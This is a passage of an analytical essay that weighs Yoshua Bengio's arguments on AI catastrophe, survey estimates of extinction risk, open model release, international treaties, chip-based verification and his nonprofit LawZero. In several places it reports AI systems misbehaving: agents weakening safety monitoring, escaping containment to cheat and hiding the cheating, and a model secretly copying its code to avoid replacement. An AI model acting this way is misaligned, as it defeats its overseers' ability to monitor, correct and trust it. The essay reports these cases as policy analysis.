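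This argument is among the strongest in the post. It assumes no malice, and it also applies to LeCun's hard-wired objectives, since somebody has to write them. OpenAI has since published a series of cases in which its agents misbehaved. In two cases described in October 2026, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. The cases were far from catastrophic, but they involved the kind of misreading that Bengio's argument predicts.

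He also argues that companies will not reliably choose safety when it conflicts with profit, and cites fossil fuels and the drug thalidomide. These are also analogies, but closer ones, because they involve companies under the same pressure to make a profit. Thalidomide supports him better than he suggests. He dates it to before the FDA, the American drug regulator, but the FDA already existed and kept the drug off the American market, while thousands of children elsewhere were born with deformities. However, companies do have a commercial reason to make AI controllable, because customers want products that do as they ask, though this reason is weakest for rare disasters that mostly harm other people.

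### The price of caution

Accelerationists say that slowing AI down would delay enormous benefits. Bengio replies that living longer doesn't justify risking everyone's death, and that it may be worth finding the cure for cancer a little later. He doesn't say how much later, or how much risk the delay would remove.

The reply depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of extinction. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so delaying a complete cure by one year would lead to about ten million deaths. With eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by an eighth of a percentage point would save roughly the same number on average. The reduction needed to justify the delay is larger if we also count other diseases and smaller if we count future generations. The delay is worthwhile only if people use the time to make AI safer.

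Bengio adds that many accelerationists are very rich people or lobbyists who stand to profit. Their financial interest is a reason to check their arguments, but it doesn't refute them, and plenty of people without fortunes agree with the accelerationists. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers what rate of AI progress would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 38% chose faster, 35% slower and 27% the current rate.

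Some campaigners have asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophe because it draws attention away from the harm AI already does to human rights. He answers that nobody asks people to stop discussing climate change so that child labour gets more attention, and that both camps want regulation. Whether attention to one AI risk reduces attention to another is an empirical question that the comparison doesn't settle. His point about regulation is stronger, although the two camps may want different rules. Researchers worry about both kinds of risk. In the same survey, 86% thought that AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of worsening inequality.

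### Futility and open release

Some people argue that regulation is pointless if the scientific principles behind AGI are already known. Bengio accepts that they may be, but says that even reducing the probability of a catastrophe would be a gain. He suggests that regulators set broad principles, as American aviation law does, and rely on nonprofit organizations that compete to design better tests. Governments could also require AI companies to put independent scientists and representatives of the public on their boards. His logic is sound, since an imperfect measure can still help, but each proposal would still need evidence that it works.

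Bengio finds it harder to judge open release, in which a company publishes a model's parameters so that anyone can run and modify it. He admits that this may currently do more good than harm, because it allows academics to study safety and the models do not yet seem capable of catastrophe. But he objects to letting company heads decide when that has changed. He compares future models to the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus, which few people would want to publish. The analogy assumes that the models would be as dangerous as the virus, and the two sides disagree about that.

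A popular argument for openness is that good AIs will defeat bad ones, because there are more good people than bad. Bengio replies that an owner's good intentions don't guarantee a well-behaved AI, as the loophole argument shows. He adds that the majority doesn't always win, because some weapons favour the attacker. A rogue AI could develop a pathogen in secret and release it everywhere at once, while the defenders would still have to find a cure. Human attackers hesitate to use such weapons because they could fall ill themselves, but an AI couldn't. This is a good reason not to be sure that the good AIs would win, though it doesn't show that they would lose.

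The number of people with access matters too. In the FAQ, Bengio says that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much. If each of n users has a probability p of causing a disaster, independently of the others, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is one in 100,000, a disaster is almost certain with a million users. Restricting access to ten thousand users lowers the chance to nearly 10%, and restricting it to a thousand lowers it to about 1%, a hundredfold reduction. So restricting access helps a great deal, but less than Bengio says when the risk is high to begin with.

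One argument for open models is that if only a few companies can train and control the best AI, they will have enormous influence over everyone else. Bengio concedes this, and proposes broader control of those companies and supervised access for trusted researchers. The concession has become more important because by 2026 he thought a small group using AI to seize power was more likely than loss of control. He also conceded in the FAQ that many safe AIs of similar ability would help to counter a rogue one, but worried that one developer might suddenly get far ahead of the rest.

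Narayanan and Kapoor add that restrictions would definitely hurt people who benefit from open models, while the risk they guard against is speculative. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a paper they wrote with many others, proposes judging an open model by how much danger it adds beyond that of existing tools. This is a sensible test, but somebody has to apply it before release, because a developer can't recall or repair copies that other people have downloaded. Attackers also exploit flaws in closed models, but the owners can fix those flaws.

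### Pascal's wager and the 5% figure

Pascal argued that people should believe in God because disbelief risks an eternity in hell. An infinite loss outweighs everything else no matter how improbable it is, so the same reasoning would justify acting on any absurd threat. Some critics say that people who worry about extinction from AI make this mistake. Bengio replies that the losses need not be infinite and that the probability is not tiny, since the median AI researcher in a recent survey put it at 5%.

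His figure comes from the survey that Grace and colleagues ran in October 2023, not in December as he says. They contacted researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. About 15% responded (2,778 people, including Bengio). Nearly all answered a general question about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. They also answered one of three questions, assigned at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

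| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Bengio reports the median correctly, but the survey answers are inconsistent. Extinction caused by an inability to control AI is one form of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet its median was twice as high, as it also was in 2022. Respondents also gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of automating every occupation only by 2116.

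Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in AI Impacts' survey because he thought many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. People who had given the subject little thought also gave a median of 5%. This makes it unlikely that the result came from worried people volunteering, but it doesn't rule out an effect from the questions' wording. AI Impacts accepts that experts' predictions are unreliable and that many respondents may have had something other than literal extinction in mind.

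Other surveys had different results. In the 2025 journal version of their paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues cite a tournament in which AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100. "Superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. A later survey by University College London reached over 4,000 researchers. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that most of them worry more about other things, but AI Impacts points out that the survey's response rate was only 4%.

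Field found that 78% of experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that different goals lead to the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. The experts who were least concerned also knew the least about AI safety. Ignorance may explain their lack of concern, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about the subject.

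Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all such numbers. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can use physics to estimate the risk from asteroids. Extinction from AI has no comparable past cases and no reliable theory, so the estimates are guesses. A forecaster's record doesn't help either, because someone who greatly exaggerates rare risks can still have an excellent one. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better.

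Bengio's next reply concedes part of this. He trusts the 5% "to some extent", as he would economists' long-term forecasts, and says that polls alone should not drive policy. The comparison with economists is weak, because they have past recessions and booms to learn from. His earlier FAQ has a more useful approach, which breaks the risk into four probabilities:

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

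A is the probability that a midsize company could afford to build superhuman AI within ten years. B is the probability that someone deliberately tells such an AI to do something catastrophic, C that someone makes one autonomous and dangerously misaligned, and D that existing defences protect us anyway. If the first three are each 50% and D is 90%, the risk is 3.75%. Raising D to 99% lowers the risk to 0.375%, close to the superforecasters' figure. The result can depend heavily on one guess, and the formula doesn't make the guesses reliable.

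The reply to Pascal's wager holds despite the criticism of the survey, because it doesn't depend on the 5% figure. Even a 0.38% chance of eight billion deaths amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, which no government would dismiss. The reply would fail only if there were good reason to think the risk was many times smaller still, and the lack of reliable estimates is not such a reason.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of AI's progress are more useful, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* supports this view. The median forecast was mostly right about benchmarks related to AI research. Three-quarters of those forecasters also gave more than a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, but by Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, the accuracy of the benchmark forecasts is not evidence that these risk estimates are right.

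Some of the people closest to the technology have become more alarmed. According to The Jerusalem Post, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". These are individual judgements and are open to the same objections as the survey. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is well above the 35% who preferred slower progress in 2023, although the questions differed.

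Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of their essay objected that nobody can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor more cautiously advise choosing policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible. Bengio's proposals for safety research and independent testing fit that advice more easily than his case for slowing down, which depends much more on how large the risk is.

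## The October paper: AGI, national security and treaties

Slowing AI down is harder to defend if a rival country carries on at full speed. Bengio took up this problem in October 2024 in a paper for the Aspen Strategy Group, part of the collection *Intelligent Defense*. He thanks Susan Rice, a former American national security adviser, for her comments. He was writing for security policymakers, who tend to worry that an enemy will get a powerful new weapon first. Bengio agrees that this is a danger, but argues that rushing to prevent it could make other dangers worse.

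### Four threats

An adversary could use AGI to attack a country, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. AI could also damage democracy through fake videos and arguments tailored to each voter. One company, government or individual could gain unchecked power by building the first ASI and using it to stop everyone else from building one. And people could lose control of an AI because its developers were careless or someone wanted it to be free.

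Bengio uses history to explain the danger of unchecked power. Postal systems, newspapers and later fax machines let large numbers of people organize, and no single person could easily defeat an organized majority. An ASI could end this balance because its owner might no longer need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders.

Bengio's central claim is that racing to reach AGI before adversaries could greatly increase the risks to democracy and the risks of unchecked power and loss of control. This is plausible, because a government in a hurry has less time to test its systems and can use the emergency to justify secrecy and putting a few people in charge. He adds that totalitarian regimes are bad at correcting their mistakes, so they might let a rogue AI emerge by accident. But he doesn't estimate how much racing would increase any of these risks.

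### The evidence from 2024

Much of Bengio's evidence concerns o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering and released in September 2024. It was the first to reach "medium" on OpenAI's scale for the risk of helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. He points out that OpenAI's policies ruled out releasing anything above medium. However, the limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could still release a higher-rated model if safeguards reduced its risk to medium or below. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "high" for biological and chemical capability, and released it with extra safeguards.

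Bengio also reports a rise from 35.5% to 97.8% on Blocksworld, a planning test in which a program rearranges stacks of blocks. In the evaluation he cites, by Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, the lower score is that of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. Another older model, Llama 3.1, had already scored 62.6%, and o1 fell to about 53% when the researchers disguised the same problems with unfamiliar words. The improvement was therefore smaller and more fragile than it appears from his figures. Still, he correctly expected better planning to produce more capable agents. Two years later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, from September 2026, he said that companies' agents had escaped containment to cheat on tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating.

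As evidence of the threat to democracy, Bengio cites a study in which people debated either GPT-4 or another person. He says GPT-4 was substantially more persuasive than the humans when it could see the other person's Facebook page, but the researchers, Francesco Salvi and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL, gave it only a few questionnaire answers, such as age, education and political affiliation. With those answers, GPT-4 had about 80% higher odds of moving a participant towards its side than a human opponent did. For instance, if a human moved 30 people in 100, GPT-4 would move about 44. The result is more worrying than Bengio's version because GPT-4 needed so little information. But the study measured opinions straight after a short debate, so it doesn't show that the effect lasts or changes votes.

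The blog version adds that the forecasting site Metaculus put the probability of AGI before 2027 at over 20%. Less than a month of 2026 remains, and whether AGI has arrived depends on how it is defined. Either way, one outcome can't show whether 20% was a good forecast.

### Four remedies

Bengio wants large investments in research on AI with safety guarantees, so that results are ready before any company reaches AGI. Making developers liable for major harm would encourage some of this work, but he thinks non-profit organizations may do it better because they have fewer conflicts of interest. He also warns that a country that shared all its safety research would help its rivals build stronger systems, because guardrails have to predict harm and better predictions require more capable AI. He would share general methods for evaluating risks and installing guardrails, but withhold work that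 mainly adds capability.

The next remedy is for governments to see and control what the leading companies do. Regulation might be enough. If not, Bengio suggests a partnership in which most frontier work happens in secure facilities overseen by the government, and companies sell safe products based on that work. He considers outright nationalization unlikely.

An umbrella of this kind might concentrate power, because the government would control both the army and the most capable AI. Bengio's third remedy addresses this risk with new checks and balances to prevent any person, company or government from abusing ASI. They would have to prevent even a "self-coup", in which a leader who came to power legally seizes more power illegally. He proposes a network of non-profit labs in different countries, which governments would fund at arm's length and oversee jointly. One model is CERN, the European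 physics laboratory, whose host countries also have obligations to the International Atomic Energy Agency. He calls both organizations non-governmental, but governments created and run them. In the blog version he adds that shared control might reassure nuclear-armed dictatorships, which could otherwise do something desperate if they expected to lose the race.

The weak point of this answer is timing. In an emergency, a government could take over a lab within weeks, but Bengio expects the institutional and legal changes to take years, so power would be concentrated before the restraints on it existed. Giving every lab in the network the most advanced model would also give thieves more places to steal it from, while keeping it in one lab would leave power concentrated there.

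His last remedy is technology for checking whether countries comply with a treaty. He says that without it, a treaty couldn't prevent an arms race, and countries might not even sign.

### Treaties and checks built into chips

In the July post, Bengio had already answered people who think treaties can't work. A treaty needs a common interest and a way to verify compliance. He thinks the common interest is survival, since a rogue ASI would not respect any border. He believes that democracies protect human rights much better than autocracies, and calls the rivalry with China "a tragic dilemma". But he notes that China also fears what the United States might do with AI. He worries that governments will prioritize the threat of an enemy's supremacy because it is familiar, while loss of control seems speculative. He also wants poorer countries to join, but thinks they will do so only if the treaty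 shares the benefits of AI and forbids using it to dominate others.

Nuclear history supports Bengio on verification. Countries could limit their nuclear weapons because they could check on each other. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme after signing it. Bengio also mentions the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control. He later blamed its failure on a race that neither side would leave first. But the Soviet Union also objected that the Americans would keep their bombs until the controls were in place, and that it would have no veto over punishments for violations. An AI treaty would have to settle the same questions of timing and vetoes.

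AI is harder to inspect than missiles because it is mostly software, which is easy to change and hide. But training the most advanced models takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, which very few companies can make. Bengio therefore proposes building the checks into the chips. For example, each chip could contain a tamper-resistant unit, and its manufacturer would register where it went. An authority chosen by both sides would examine a training program and add a digital signature if the program complied with the treaty. The chip would check for the signature and run only programs that had one. It could also record how much computing it had done, which inspectors could compare with what the country had declared.

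This system would fail if training a dangerous model came to need far less computing. Suppose such a model takes 20,000 chips to train. If better methods cut the computing required a thousandfold, 20 chips would be enough, and nobody could keep track of every group of 20. Bengio calls a reduction of many orders of magnitude "possible but far from certain". Yet *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a paper by Ho and colleagues that he cites in October, estimates that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction would take less than seven years. Chip checks would therefore work only for a limited time, and a treaty would have to keep lowering its limits.

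Theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, would defeat the system faster, because anyone who has them can run or adapt the model cheaply on ordinary chips. Bengio says the leading companies lack a strong culture of security, and he wants them to tighten computer and physical security before they reach AGI.

In 2024 Bengio wrote that no reliable way to verify an AI treaty existed. Researchers have since proposed verification methods in more detail. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) concluded that countries could eventually use six largely independent methods, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and whistleblowers. Using them would make verification less dependent on chip design, but they still needed development.

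### Should democracies race?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues for racing to build ASI in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects ASI to give a decisive military advantage, so a dictatorship that built it first might dominate the world permanently. He thinks a treaty would be unstable because even a small lead would be so valuable that each side would be tempted to break it. He also argues that a big lead makes AI safer, since a country could stop for six months to solve a safety problem and still be ahead if its lead were two years, but not if it were two months.

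The point about leads is a serious objection to Bengio, because a country that slows down too early may be unable to slow down later, when it matters most. But a lead only helps if the country that has it is willing to use it to make AI safer.

The choice also depends on what the rival does. Suppose racing carries a 20% chance of losing control of AI and a 10% chance of domination by the rival, while going slowly carries chances of 5% and 40%. Racing then cuts the risk of domination by 30 points and adds 15 points to the risk of losing control, so it is worthwhile if domination is more than half as bad as losing control. If the rival slows down too, going slowly might carry only a 15% chance of domination. Racing would then cut that risk by just 5 points, so it would be worthwhile only if domination were more than three times as bad as losing control, which is hard to believe if losing control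 could mean extinction. These numbers are invented, but they show why verification matters so much to Bengio's plan, since a government that can't check whether its rival has slowed down will assume that it hasn't.

Bengio still compares AI with nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 he called for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Other critics reject the comparison. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that governments shouldn't try to restrict it to a few trusted organizations. They say the knowledge needed to train models is widespread and the cost keeps falling, so only extreme measures could enforce such restrictions. If they worked, society would depend on those few organizations,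 and a failure at one of them could do great damage. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient, with better defences against particular attacks and many competing developers.

They are right that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, which is hard to make and can be measured by inspectors. Advanced chips come closest, but only for now. Resilience is also useful however fast AI progresses. But it requires time to notice and fix problems, which Bengio doubts we will have. The two approaches are partly compatible, since he also asks for several layers of protection and says that none is enough alone.

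### The remedies since 2024

Bengio has pursued the research himself through LawZero, the non-profit he founded in June 2025 to develop his Scientist AI. In *Introducing LawZero*, he describes an experiment in which a model that learned it would be replaced secretly copied its code to the system where the new version would run. He says he founded LawZero because of such behaviour. The Logic reports that LawZero raised an initial US$30 million from donors, and LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation in August 2025. Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million in September 2026, according to LawZero (2026). Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that LawZero will open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada.

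This resembles the government-funded labs of the 2024 paper, although LawZero says it is a non-profit partly to insulate itself from government pressure. Having two government funders makes it less dependent on either. But Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, praised the investment for helping ensure AI is built "on Canadian terms", which is quite different from joint control by many countries.

Governments have made less progress on controlling the leading companies. At the Security Council, Bengio called for licences and compulsory liability insurance for frontier AI, and said developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy. Three major proposals in the US Congress would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none had become law by early December. Letting a government block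 models would concentrate less power than Bengio's umbrella, because the government would not gain the use of the models it blocked.

After their leaders met in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed from the Chinese side. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. In November, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quoted the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on an agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This would be extremely hard to verify, since inspectors would need to see how each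 military makes its decisions. At the same summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

The United States also uses chips to stay ahead. AsiaOne reports Bessent's view that the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own. He thinks China is probably many years behind. If China catches up, other governments will lose most of the influence they have because there are so few suppliers, and checks in Chinese chips will depend on China's consent.

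Bengio has kept pressing for international rules. In October 2026 he and Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). But he no longer expects enough government regulation in time. That month, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he appealed to the companies' researchers to leave, writing that safety work inside the companies wasn't slowing the race enough. He argued that no country or company is ready to build self-improving AI safely, and so rejected both the argument that the United States must build it before China does and each company's claim that only it would use such AI morally.

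Bengio concedes that people who stay at AI companies have far more information and resources than outsiders. If the most careful staff leave, less careful people may take over their work, and fewer insiders will be left to report treaty violations, which is one way to verify compliance. But companies compete fiercely for good researchers, so losing many of them could slow the race, and organizations such as LawZero need staff. A researcher who can delay an unsafe release probably does more good by staying than one whose warnings the managers ignore.
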